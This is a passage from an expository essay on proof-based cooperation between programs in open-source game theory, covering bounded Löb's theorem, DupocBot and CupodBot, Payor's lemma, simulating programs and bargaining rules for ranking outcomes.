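Whether a program should exploit CooperateBot is open to question, since FairBot's willingness to cooperate with it might seem like a virtue. LaVictoire and colleagues reply that it seems so because we think of the programs as people. They give the example of somebody with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect friends. The virus could have mutated into a form that puts its host in hospital, for a small chance of a wider outbreak, but has not. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates unconditionally, and nobody thinks the patient should cooperate in return by spreading the infection.

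The example is a joke, as its inventors admit, but the reasoning holds for the game as defined. CooperateBot's action does not depend on its opponent's, so a player gains nothing by cooperating with it. If a player cared about CooperateBot's welfare, the payoffs would have to include that concern, and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, so it defects against the repaired ordered search, just as FairBot does. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs that cause the same problem, called WaitFairBots. For each number K, there is a WaitFairBot that cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. PA cannot prove that any of them cooperates, because it cannot prove that PA+K is consistent. A program that searches stronger theories may be able to cooperate with some of them. But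 according to Barasz and colleagues, a modal agent that defects against DefectBot does not reach mutual cooperation with any WaitFairBot whose K is large enough.

PrudentBot also doesn't use a ranked list. Its programmer chose cooperation as the goal in advance and wrote that into the code, which is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma because mutual cooperation is the obvious goal. Barasz and colleagues note that programs modelled on FairBot and PrudentBot can be written for other finite games, and that these turn any such game into a coordination or bargaining problem between the programs, but they leave open how the programs should solve it.

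## Ordered search when proofs must be short

The programs so far could search proofs of any length. A real program has to stop eventually, so its author limits proof length, and the search fails if no proof within the limit works. The limit partly helps an ordered search, because PA can prove that a limited search fails but can never prove that an unlimited one does. However, the proof of failure may be too long for the next search to find.

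### Löb's theorem with a length limit

The programs in the 2010 post already had a limit on proof length. A reader asked Cousin it for an argument that every step of the cooperation proof would fit within that limit, since one step might need a longer proof no matter how high the limit was. Löb's theorem does not answer this, because it guarantees that a proof exists but does not bound its length.

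Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, supplied a version that does. He measures length in characters, because a proof of three lines is not short if one of the lines is too long for any computer to store. Write □[k]A for "A has a proof of at most k characters". The theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate", and a length limit f(k) that may vary with k:

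*If the theory proves, for all k at once, that □[f(k)]p(k) → p(k), then there is a threshold above which it proves p(k) for every k.*

The theory can be PA with binary numerals and abbreviations added. How fast the limit f(k) must grow depends on how long a proof the theory needs to verify one of its own proofs. Let E(n) be the number of characters the theory needs to prove that a given sentence has a proof of n characters. Then f(k) must outgrow E(c log k) for every constant c, where log k is roughly the number of binary digits in k. Critch expects E(n) to be about proportional to n in systems designed for easy checking. If so, any limit that outgrows log k is enough, including FairBot's limit of k.

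The logarithm comes from the proof, which follows that of Löb's theorem with a length limit attached to every box. The self-referential sentence L(k) is equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". Critch chooses g to grow faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). The usual steps then show that, for all large k, a proof of L(k) within g(k) characters would make p(k) true. This conditional is equivalent to L(k), so the theory has proved L(k) for all large k in one proof of fixed length. Substituting a particular k adds about log k characters. For large k, the resulting proof of L(k) is shorter than g(k) characters, so p(k) follows.

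Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the program finds it and cooperates, so □[k]p(k) → p(k) holds for every k, and the theorem applies. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBot does against its copy, and he reports that none gave a correct argument at first. Most expected each program to wait for the other until both ran out of proofs to check.

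The two programs need not be copies or have the same limit. A proof about a long program has to refer to that program, so Critch lets each search run somewhat past its basic limit, depending on the length of the opponent's code. If E is proportional to n, a suitable multiple of the square of that length is enough. A program is "fair" if it provably cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. With this allowance, two fair programs with basic limits m and n cooperate whenever both limits are above some threshold.

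### The cost of showing that a search failed

With this theorem in place of Löb's, two programs that share an ordering still play its top entry if their proof-length limit is high enough. Lower entries are harder, because proving that a program will play one still requires proving that its earlier searches failed.

If a search covers only proofs of at most k characters, "the search found nothing" is a claim about finitely many strings, so PA can prove it, if it is true, by checking them all. A program can therefore use PA for every search and give later searches higher limits, as commenters suggested in 2010. Whether this is practical depends on whether failure can be proved in less space than it takes to list every candidate.

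Suppose the only way to prove that a search failed is to reject every candidate proof one at a time. Let proofs be strings of binary digits, and let the first search cover strings of length 20, of which there are 2²⁰, or about a million. A proof that this search failed has at least a million digits, even at one digit per candidate, so the second search needs a length limit of at least a million. For a third entry, the program would also need a proof that the second search failed. The second search has about 2^1,000,000 candidates, a number with more than 300,000 decimal digits, so no computer could list them.

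Nobody has proved that things are this bad. The question belongs to computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work of solving or checking them grows with their size. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time bounded by a fixed power of the question's size. "Does this sentence have a proof of at most n characters?" is in NP, if n counts towards the question's size, because the proof itself is the certificate. co-NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. "Is this sentence without a proof of at most n characters?" is in co-NP, because a proof would show that the answer is "no", but a program with an ordering needs a certificate that the answer is "yes".

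Most complexity theorists believe that NP and co-NP are different, but this is unproven. The question about proof length is among the hardest in NP, so if the classes differ, no theory with quickly checkable proofs has short proofs of failure for every failed search. If they are the same, some method can certify every failure briefly. Even if they differ, a proof of failure might still be shorter than the full list, and the hard cases might not turn up in ordinary games.

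One of the earlier examples is much easier than the worst case. In the coordination game, player 1's program looked first for a proof that both programs play X and then for a proof that both play Y, while its opponent always played Y. If the first search had a limit of k characters and succeeded, adding the short proof that the opponent plays Y would give a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than k. To show that the first search fails, it is therefore enough to prove that PA has no proof of a contradiction of about that length.

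PA proves this for each particular length. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof cannot be shorter than some small fixed power of k. Pudlák also showed in the 1980s that some larger fixed power of k is enough. So the second search needs a limit that is a power of k, far less than 2ᵏ.

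A proof that a search fails does not always fit within that search's own length limit, so giving all the searches the same limit, though simpler, may not work. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the theory is sound, the search must fail, because finding a proof would make AntiBot cooperate and the proof's conclusion false. AntiBot therefore defects. But a proof of at most k characters that the search fails and AntiBot therefore defects would be the proof AntiBot searches for, and finding it would make AntiBot cooperate. So no such proof exists within the limit, although a longer one does.

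### DupocBot and CupodBot

Proofs of failure also matter for programs that have no ordering. Critch, Dennis and Russell, in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study two programs that search for proofs of at most k characters. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with that limit. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is DupocBot with the two actions swapped. In the simplest version, both programs go through all strings of up to k characters in alphabetical order and check whether each one proves the required statement.

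The limit on proof length can change the result even against DefectBot. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot finds no proof that DefectBot defects, because none is that short, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof, defects and gets 1. If the theory is sound, then at every limit DupocBot is unexploitable, like FairBot, and CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it.

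If there were no limit on proof length, DupocBot would defect against CupodBot and CupodBot would cooperate. CupodBot cooperates only if its search fails, and DupocBot defects only if its own search fails, so each program searches for a proof that the other's search fails. Any such proof would show that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove by Gödel's second theorem, so both searches fail.

This argument no longer works when proofs are limited to k characters, because PA does prove that particular limited searches fail, and one of these proofs might fit within the limit. Critch, Dennis and Russell left the result open.

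Duclaux and colleagues solved this problem by using the symmetry between the two programs. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot. The researchers work in PA with two new symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1. The axiom does not specify which is which, so the theory treats the two actions symmetrically. Exchanging the symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

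DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot. The exchange turns this statement into "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which is what CupodBot looks for a proof of. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect, and DupocBot would have found a proof of something false. Both searches therefore fail for every limit k, so DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

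The argument succeeds where direct attempts stall because it never estimates the length of a proof of failure. But it requires the theory to be exactly symmetrical. Critch, Dennis and Russell did not specify a particular theory, and in one where statements about cooperation took more characters than statements about defection, one search might succeed while the other failed. The method also does not extend to most other encounters, because few pairs of programs are mirror images.

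### The machine-checked results and the open ones

Duclaux and colleagues formalized all of this in about 159,000 lines of Lean 4, where a small program called the kernel checks every step. They designed the definitions and statements, and language-model agents wrote most of the proofs over about two months. Because the kernel checks each proof, readers don't need to trust whoever or whatever wrote it. They still have to trust ten definitions, such as the definition of proof length, and an existing Lean library of mathematical logic.

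By far the largest part, about 96,000 lines, concerns the quantity that Critch called E. Critch, Dennis and Russell had assumed that it grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem. Two DupocBots therefore cooperate at every sufficiently high limit. The result does not specify how high the limit must be, and the bound alone does not guarantee a practical threshold, because k overtakes the sixteenth power of log k only at around 10³². The real threshold may be far lower.

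The work also exposed a mistake by Critch, Dennis and Russell. They had described a program that defects if it finds a proof of "if this program cooperates, its opponent defects", and stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. The program actually defects against everyone once its limit is high enough. A proof of the conditional would make the program defect, which would make the conditional true because its first half would be false. By the bounded theorem, the conditional is therefore provable, whatever the opponent does.

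The main results cover twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, including each program with its own copy. Lean has verified a definite outcome for 69 pairs. For the other nine, it has verified only what happens if a certain proof fits within the limit and what happens if it doesn't.

One of the nine involves a program called CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove this, which requires a proof of at most k characters that a search with limit k fails. If such a proof exists, both programs get 2. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and gets 3.

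Adding a few lines to such a proof would give a proof in the theory, about k characters long, that the theory has no contradiction of about k characters. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, whether this statement has a proof that short is an open question. The bounds of Friedman and Pudlák do not settle it, because they allow for proofs both shorter and longer than k characters.

The same question arises for PrudentBot, which had the best record among the idealised programs. Against a proof-searching opponent, its test involving DefectBot requires a proof that the opponent's search fails, which is why the idealised version used PA+1. If a limited version uses the same limit k for both tests, nobody knows whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with a copy of itself. Duclaux and colleagues show that in both cases the two programs cooperate if the proof of failure fits within the limit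 and defect if it does not. In their study of populations of programs, they first assume that such proofs do not fit, then repeat the analysis assuming that they do.

If every entry in an ordering has the same limit, this question arises at each entry after the first. The natural way to avoid it is to use the longer limits that the 2010 commenters proposed.

### Payor's lemma

Another way to save length would be to make the cooperation proof itself shorter. James Payor's lemma does this by replacing Löb's theorem with a simpler step:

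*If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.*

Let x be the statement that both programs cooperate. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads □x → x as a kind of trustworthiness: if the programs verify that they will cooperate, then they do. The lemma applies when the programs cooperate on finding a proof that they are trustworthy in this sense. Each program's code is then:

*Search for a PA proof that, if PA proves that both programs cooperate, then both cooperate. On finding one, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

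If such a proof exists, both programs find it and cooperate, which gives the lemma's premise. The rest takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), since a true statement follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by the first two derivability conditions.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the premise.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by the first condition.
6. x, from lines 5 and 3.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this proof needs neither the third derivability condition nor a specially constructed self-referential sentence. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* compares the proof's length, about six lines, with about 18 for a proof that first derives Löb's theorem. The estimate that the method is three times as efficient comes from this comparison.

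The estimate counts lines of reasoning, while a program's limit applies to characters. A program that had Löb's theorem available as a ready-made rule would not have to prove it again either. The lemma as stated concerns proofs of any length. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* gives five variants of the method, and a reply in a discussion of it describes a version with a limit of k steps as the next thing to work out. A shorter proof could lower the limit at which two programs start to cooperate, which would be useful given how little anyone knows about that threshold.

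The lemma does not help a program get past the first entry in its ordering. Let x₁ and x₂ be the top two entries. The code guarantees x₂ only if PA proves □x₂ → x₂ and the search for a proof of □x₁ → x₁ has failed. The lemma's premise cannot include the second condition, so the program still needs a proof that the first search failed. That failure is no easier to prove than before, because Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) and □x equivalent, as *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out. Without a length limit, the new search therefore succeeds in exactly the same cases as the old one.

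According to the same post, Löb's theorem fits naturally into a general procedure that looks for the best outcome a program can bring about by proving it, whereas the strategy built on Payor's lemma is for a known game in which somebody has already defined what counts as cooperation. The post tries to turn the strategy into a general procedure, partly because Payor's lemma might extend better to reasoning with probabilities, but does not arrive at one that its author is confident in.

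### Programs that run each other

A program can avoid proofs by running its opponent and copying what it does. At every call, it has a small chance of cooperating without running anything, so that the runs eventually end.

A simulating program of this kind also cooperates with DupocBot. Let p(k) be the statement that the simulating program is certain to cooperate with DupocBot when DupocBot's limit is k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot finds it and cooperates. The simulating program then cooperates too, either by copying DupocBot or by stopping early and cooperating anyway. So □[k]p(k) → p(k) holds for every k. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, p(k) has a short enough proof once k is large, so both programs cooperate, even though only DupocBot searches for proofs. There is no endless regress because DupocBot's search always stops.

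The simulating program may take a very long time to stop, however, because copying DupocBot requires running its whole search. In the simplest version, that search can go through every string of up to k characters. Caspar Oesterheld, who proposed the simulating programs, argues that two of them reach cooperation with much less computation than two programs that search for proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell reply that proof search could become the method that needs less computation if programs first tried the statements most likely to resolve the circular predictions between them, instead of trying strings in alphabetical order.

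Other simulating programs are less compatible with DupocBot, again because a search fails. DupocBot does cooperate, however, with a program that runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result. DupocBot cooperates with CooperateBot because it finds a proof, and it is easy to prove that a search succeeds by exhibiting what it finds. DupocBot can therefore prove that this program will cooperate.

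Suppose a program runs its opponent against DefectBot and cooperates if the opponent defects, much like PrudentBot's second test. DupocBot defects against DefectBot because its proof search finds nothing. The simulating program finds this out by running the search to the end, but DupocBot has to prove that the search finds nothing, and its proof must fit within the same limit as the search.

The Lean results include a case where DupocBot faces this difficulty. Duclaux and colleagues find that DBot, a program that runs its opponent's code, cooperates with DupocBot at every high enough limit, but whether DupocBot cooperates in return depends on the open question about proof length. CupodBot and DBot cooperate with each other regardless of the answer, because CupodBot needs no proof to cooperate.

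## When the two programs rank outcomes differently

Besides limits on proof length, another obstacle to moving down an ordering is that the two players may rank different outcomes first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this did no harm once the later search used a stronger theory, because both players ranked mutual cooperation second. In the coordination game, the players also disagree about which outcome comes second.

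### Two conflicting lists

Player 1 ranks XX first and YY second, for payoffs of 2 and 1, and player 2 ranks them the other way round. The mismatches XY and YX pay less than either player's threat point, so suppose that both authors leave them out. With no limit on proof length, and with the second search in PA+1, the programs read:

*Player 1: if PA proves XX, play X. Otherwise, if PA+1 proves YY, play Y. Otherwise play the default action.*

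*Player 2: if PA proves YY, play Y. Otherwise, if PA+1 proves XX, play X. Otherwise play the default action.*

One might expect one of the programs to give way to the other. In fact all four searches fail. For the first two, consider again what the programs would do if PA were inconsistent:

1. PA ⊢ □⊥ → XY. An inconsistent PA proves both XX and YY, so player 1's program plays X and player 2's plays Y.
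2. PA ⊢ XX → ¬□⊥ and PA ⊢ YY → ¬□⊥, from line 1, since XY rules out both matches.

A PA proof of either match would therefore give a PA proof that PA is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem rules that out. PA+1 can follow this reasoning, so it proves that both first searches fail. The same thing then happens one level up, where □₁A again means "PA+1 proves A":

3. PA+1 ⊢ □₁⊥ → YX. Both programs reach their second search. An inconsistent PA+1 proves YY, so player 1's program plays Y, and it also proves XX, so player 2's program plays X.
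4. PA+1 ⊢ XX → ¬□₁⊥ and PA+1 ⊢ YY → ¬□₁⊥, from line 3.

Gödel's theorem applies to PA+1 too, so PA+1 proves neither match, and both programs fall back on their default actions. Repeating the two lists in still stronger theories does not change the outcome, because whenever one program is searching for XX, the other is searching for YY.

The payoffs now depend entirely on the defaults:

| | Player 2 defaults to X | Player 2 defaults to Y |
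|---|---|---|
| Player 1 defaults to X | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 defaults to Y | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If each program defaults to its own player's favourite, they play XY, and if each defaults to the other player's favourite, they play YX. Both players get 0 either way. If both programs default to X, they play XX, but the proof searches contribute nothing to that result. The table is the original coordination game with default actions in place of actions, so the players face the same disagreement when they choose the defaults.

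A reader of the 2010 post on cooperation between programs asked about a case like this, in which two programs follow the original recipe but rank the results of X and Y differently. Nobody in the thread worked it out. One commenter expected a result slightly worse than the best, and said this was the bargaining problem itself, which the recipe did not solve. Another thought one program might trick the other.

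The original recipe searches for proofs in PA at every step and lists every outcome, including mismatches. In the coordination game it leads to XY, much as it led player 1's program to play X against an opponent that always plays Y. A proof of XY again makes XY true. If PA is inconsistent, this follows from line 1, and if PA is consistent, it follows because no earlier search succeeds. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves XY. Each program plays its own player's favourite and both players get 0, whatever the defaults. The first reply was right about bargaining but too optimistic about the result, at least for this game.

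### Giving way to a stubborn program

The guess about trickery is partly right, although the trick is crude. Player 1's repaired search gives way to a program that always plays Y, and by the same reasoning player 2's gives way to one that always plays X. Either player can therefore get 2 by submitting a constant program against the other's repaired search.

Two repaired searches are therefore not a program equilibrium in this game, whatever their defaults. The players' payoffs never add up to more than 3, so at least one player gets less than 2 and would gain by switching to a constant program. The argument applies to any pair of programs that play best replies to constant opponents, however they find those replies.

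Vladimir Slepnev made the same point in another discussion from 2010, using a game in which two programs divide ten dollars. Each program names a whole number. If the numbers add up to at most 10, each player gets the amount its program named, and otherwise both get nothing. A program that looks for a symmetric solution names 5 against its copy. If it also plays best replies to constant programs, it names 1 against a program that always names 9. The other player can therefore submit "always name 9" instead of the copy and get 9 instead of 5.

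A reader replied that it matters where the stubborn program came from. If somebody submitted it after predicting that the other side would settle for 1, then a program that refused to settle would have removed the reason for submitting it. If nobody made that prediction, refusing only loses a dollar. The reader could not turn this into a formal argument. In a program game, the definition of equilibrium supports Slepnev, because it holds one program fixed while the other player looks for something better, and "always name 9" is easy to find. The solution, which the reader hinted at, is a program that punishes a stubborn opponent even when this lowers its own player's payoff. Tennenholtz's program does this when it holds the other player to its threat point.

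### A program that maximises its provable payoff

If the trouble comes from ranking outcomes by hand, a program might do without the list and work out for itself which action pays best. *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, which Slepnev posted in 2010 under the name Cousin it, describes such a program. The post models a decision with two programs, an agent and a world. The world runs the agent and returns a payoff. The agent can read the code of both, and does the following:

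*Search, up to some maximum length, for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent plays A, the payoff is U". Take the largest U found, and play the A that goes with it.*

The post's example is Newcomb's problem. A closed box contains 1,000,000 if a predictor foresaw that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the player would also take a second box, which contains 1,000. In the post, the world predicts the agent's choice by running the agent. It is easy to prove that taking only the closed box yields 1,000,000 and that taking both yields 1,000, so the agent takes only the closed box.

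The agent can prove at most one payoff for each action, provided that the length limit leaves room for a few extra steps. A comment beneath the post explains why this holds even for actions the agent doesn't take, where the statement "if the agent plays y, it gets payoff u" is true for every u. Suppose the agent plays x but could prove two different payoffs for another action y. It could then prove that playing y implies a contradiction, and therefore any payoff, including one larger than the payoff for x. The agent would have found that proof and played y instead. So if there is an easy proof of the natural payoff for an action, there can't also be a misleading proof of a different one.

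This works well against opponents that ignore their input. Against CooperateBot, the agent proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 3, so it defects. Against DefectBot, it proves that the values are 0 and 1 respectively, so it defects again.

It also cooperates with its twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players submit the same code, PA immediately proves that the two programs act alike. It then proves that cooperating yields 2, because the twin also cooperates, and that defecting yields 1. These proofs do not require predicting which action either program will choose, so they do not use Löb's theorem.

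### Twins with slightly different payoffs

The two programs can share their code because the game's payoffs are symmetric. If player 1's payoff for mutual cooperation rises from 2 to 2.1, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the programs now maximise different payoffs. Their code therefore differs, and a proof in PA that they act alike can no longer rely on the code being identical.

A reader tried to apply Löb's theorem. Let S be the sentence "the two programs act alike". If S has a short proof, then each program can find slightly longer proofs that cooperating leads to mutual cooperation and defecting leads to mutual defection. Both programs therefore cooperate, which makes S true. So S is true if it has a short proof, which looks like the premise that Löb's theorem needs.

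The gap Slepnev found is that a program that proves a payoff of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting will cooperate, but PA cannot prove that it will. The program plays the action with the largest payoff it has found, so a proof that it cooperates would have to rule out a proof that defecting yields 42. Such a proof would exist if PA were inconsistent, which PA cannot rule out. The same obstacle stopped the ordered searches, and Slepnev concluded that even slightly unequal payoffs break everything. His own programs in *AI cooperation in practice* had avoided it because they searched for a proof of S and never compared payoffs.

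He was right about the reader's argument, but his conclusion goes too far. Suppose that proofs can have any length and that each program goes through its own player's possible payoffs from highest to lowest, looking for an action that provably yields each one. Both programs try the actions in the same order and have the same default. The following argument shows that they act alike without showing what they do:

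1. Suppose PA proves S. Then PA proves "if player 1 cooperates, it gets its second-best payoff" exactly when it proves the same statement about player 2, because S makes the players' actions interchangeable. The same holds for every other action and rank.
2. Each search by one program therefore succeeds exactly when the corresponding search by the other does, so the programs act alike.
3. PA can prove lines 1 and 2, so PA ⊢ □S → S, and by Löb's theorem PA proves S.

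Once S is proved, each program can show that cooperating gives its player's second-best payoff and defecting gives the third-best, so both cooperate. The argument uses only the order of the payoffs, so the exact amounts, 2 and 2.1, don't matter. It also assumes no limit on proof length. In Slepnev's version, which has a limit, swapping the players in a proof may make it a few characters too long for the other program to find. Another commenter was convinced that twins with different length limits would not cooperate, but acknowledged having no proof.

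In the coordination game, the same argument shows that the programs can fail to coordinate. If each player's actions are described as "own favourite" and "other's favourite" instead of X and Y, the two players have identical rankings. If the programs try the actions in that order, PA proves that either both play their own favourites or both play each other's. Both outcomes are mismatches, so the maximisers correctly prove that they get 0 whatever they do.

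### Favouring cooperation in advance

Another design from the thread works even when the payoffs are unequal and the length limits differ. It cooperates if it finds a proof that cooperating yields u and a proof that defecting yields v, for some u greater than v. Otherwise it defects. Two such programs cooperate by Löb's theorem, because a proof of S now leads directly to cooperation and PA need not rule out any other proof.

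Slepnev objected that the program favors cooperation, since a proof that defecting yields more would not make it defect. The reader replied that it would still defect against CooperateBot, because it can prove that defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2, and a consistent theory could not also prove that cooperating yields more. Slepnev accepted this, but the reply is mistaken. Suppose PA proves that the program cooperates with CooperateBot. Then PA also proves "if it defects, it gets 1", because it proves that the program does not defect. Together with the proof that cooperating yields 2, this makes the program cooperate. A proof that the program cooperates is therefore enough to make it cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The program gets 2 when it could have had 3. PA proves both "if it defects, it gets 3" and "if it defects, it gets 1" without contradiction, because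 the program never defects.

A commenter in a separate discussion described the same trap in Newcomb's problem. A program that takes both boxes if it can prove that doing so is better, and otherwise takes one, ends up taking both and getting 1,000. Slepnev's maximiser avoids this because it compares all the payoffs it can prove, so a misleadingly low payoff for defecting would rank below the true one. That comparison also prevents PA from predicting its choice.

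The program could act as soon as it has found one payoff for each action. It would then probably find the simple, natural proofs first and defect against CooperateBot. But for two such programs to cooperate by Löb's theorem, each would have to prove that the other finds the right proofs before any others. Slepnev reported that he had tried and failed to remove the exhaustive search from his earlier argument.

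The reader eventually gave up on a related design for games with two actions per player, in which each program plays a safe default action unless it can prove that the other action is better. Suppose player 1's program chooses between X and Y, with X as the default, and player 2's chooses between A and B, with A as the default. The reader could find no argument that the programs would ever reach XB or YA, even if one of those outcomes was best for both players; the defaults had again restricted which outcomes the programs could coordinate on.

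### Enforcing an agreement and choosing one

Slepnev concluded from these attempts that making programs keep to an agreement is a separate problem from deciding which agreement is fair. Text comparison and Löb's theorem are both methods of enforcement, and either can enforce almost any idea of fairness, so replacing one with the other doesn't help decide what is fair. To extend the reader's program to many players and actions, he said, one would take an accepted way of finding a fair outcome from elsewhere, try to reach that outcome by Löb's theorem, and otherwise punish.

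The reader objected that the program contained no notion of fairness and only maximised its own payoff. It was meant for easier cases, such as symmetric games in which all players do best by choosing the same action, and nobody had claimed that it solved bargaining. This is a fair defence of the program's aim, but it does not answer Slepnev's point for games like the coordination game.

The separation between how programs enforce an agreement and which agreement they choose holds best when both programs share a list, since Löb's theorem then ensures that they play whatever is at the top. The separation is less clear when the lists conflict. In the coordination game, the outcome depended on the default action, the part of the enforcement method that a program falls back on when its proofs run out. If programs yield to opponents that always play the same action, the result also shifts towards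 whoever submits the program that yields less readily. Choosing how a program enforces agreements may therefore partly determine what it will agree to.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* makes the related argument that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have been sure of avoiding the Cuban Missile Crisis, because the ability to overcome some incompatibilities in a game is largely independent of bargaining skill. The two maximisers in the coordination game are a small example, since both get 0 even though neither makes a mistake in its reasoning.

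### Would a general maximiser solve bargaining?

Slepnev also claimed that a maximiser able to handle every game would amount to a unique solution of bargaining. If such a program played each game against itself, the results would form a rule that assigns one fair outcome to every game. Judging from the literature, he thought it extremely unlikely that anybody would find such a rule, and so equally unlikely that anybody would find the program. He made an exception for games in which players can transfer payoffs to each other like money, which he considered solved.

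The first step is sound but shows less than it seems to. Any deterministic program that plays against itself assigns an outcome to every game. Even a program that always picks the first action in alphabetical order does this, and nobody would call its results fair. Slepnev's argument is convincing only if the program reaches its results by maximising alone, with no arbitrary choice by its programmer.

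Slepnev offered a judgement of likelihood, but for programs of that kind the coordination game provides a proof. The game is the same for both players, so a program that considers only payoffs cannot choose between the two matching outcomes. Maximising alone therefore cannot handle every game. A program that also follows a convention might, but there would be many such programs, and two with different conventions could still fail to match.

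Slepnev's doubt about finding a unique rule is harder to defend. Another reader later pointed him to a 1953 paper by John Nash, which seemed to him to give a single fair outcome for every two-player game of the kind he was considering. He reported that he had tried to turn it into a form of maximisation but had so far failed. A unique rule can therefore exist once somebody has chosen the principles behind it, but players who accept different principles will still want different rules.

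Another reply suggested that bargaining and acting under uncertainty, where a program cannot hope to prove its exact payoff, would become tractable together. Slepnev answered that others had already tried making games uncertain and that it was not enough. He suspected that some games have no determinate answer because they leave out facts that determine the outcome in practice. For instance, the division in Ariel Rubinstein's model of bargaining depends on how impatient each player is, so it looks arbitrary if the description of the game omits impatience.

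The reader also suggested, as a vague hope, that the program could put its strategies in an order and look for one that provably yields a higher payoff than every strategy below it. If it found one, PA could prove that the program would choose that strategy or one above it. This is weaker than proving the exact choice, but it doesn't require a proof that the earlier searches failed, because a success in one of them could only lead the program to choose a higher strategy. The reader did not work out the details, and the program's author would still have to supply the order.

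## Ranking outcomes by a shared standard of fairness

By Löb's theorem, two programs that share a list will play its top entry, however the list is ordered. Two authors who work separately can write the same list only if they derive it from something they both know, such as the game's payoffs. Bargaining theory, which goes back to a 1950 paper by John Nash, studies rules they could use. Such a rule picks an outcome based on the payoffs the players could reach by agreement and the payoffs they get if they fail to agree.

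### Four rules and three outcomes

Suppose that two players can agree on outcome A, worth 8 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, on B, worth 4 and 3, or on C, worth 1 and 5. If they don't agree, both get 0. Four rules for ranking the outcomes are:

- **Highest sum:** add the two payoffs.
- **Highest product:** multiply the two players' gains over disagreement. This is Nash's rule.
- **Highest minimum:** compare the outcomes by the payoff of whichever player gets less. This is the egalitarian rule.
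- **Kalai–Smorodinsky:** express each payoff as a share of the most that the player could get in any outcome, which is 8 for player 1 and 5 for player 2. Then compare the outcomes by the smaller share.

| | A (8, 1) | B (4, 3) | C (1, 5) | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 | 7 | 6 | A, B, C |
| Product | 8 | 12 | 5 | B, A, C |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 | 1 | B, then A and C tied |
| Smaller share | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | B, A, C |

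The fourth rule must be adapted for a short list of outcomes. In its usual form, it picks the best outcome that gives both players exactly the same share, but here only disagreement does so, with a share of zero for each, and A, B and C do not. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, warn that the usual rule may not be well defined when there are finitely many outcomes, and the same is true of the egalitarian rule if it requires exactly equal payoffs. The version in the table follows Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, who defines the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome as the one with the largest minimum share. Tanaka and Nagahisa (2002), in *An axiomatization of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, had already found axioms for the rule that allow finite sets of outcomes.

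Now multiply player 2's payoffs by ten.

| | A (8, 10) | B (4, 30) | C (1, 50) | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18 | 34 | 51 | C, B, A |
| Product | 80 | 120 | 50 | B, A, C |
| Minimum | 8 | 4 | 1 | A, B, C |
| Smaller share | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | B, A, C |

Multiplying player 2's payoffs by ten moves the sum rule's choice from A to C and the minimum rule's from B to A, while the other two rules still choose B. The game is still the same, because payoffs describe what a player would choose, including between gambles, and player 2 makes the same choices whether its payoffs are 1, 3 and 5 or 10, 30 and 50. The unit of payoff is therefore arbitrary.

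This matters for programs because two authors may use different units. Suppose both adopt the sum rule, but one writes player 2's payoffs as in the first table and the other as in the second. One program's list then starts with A and the other's with C, so the lists conflict even though the authors share a standard of fairness. Each author also has a motive to choose the unit strategically, because larger numbers for player 2 help that player under the sum rule and hurt it under the minimum rule.

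Someone who thinks that one player's gains can be compared with another's might not mind a rule that depends on how utilities are scaled, but would still have to get both programs to use the same comparison.

### What the axioms require

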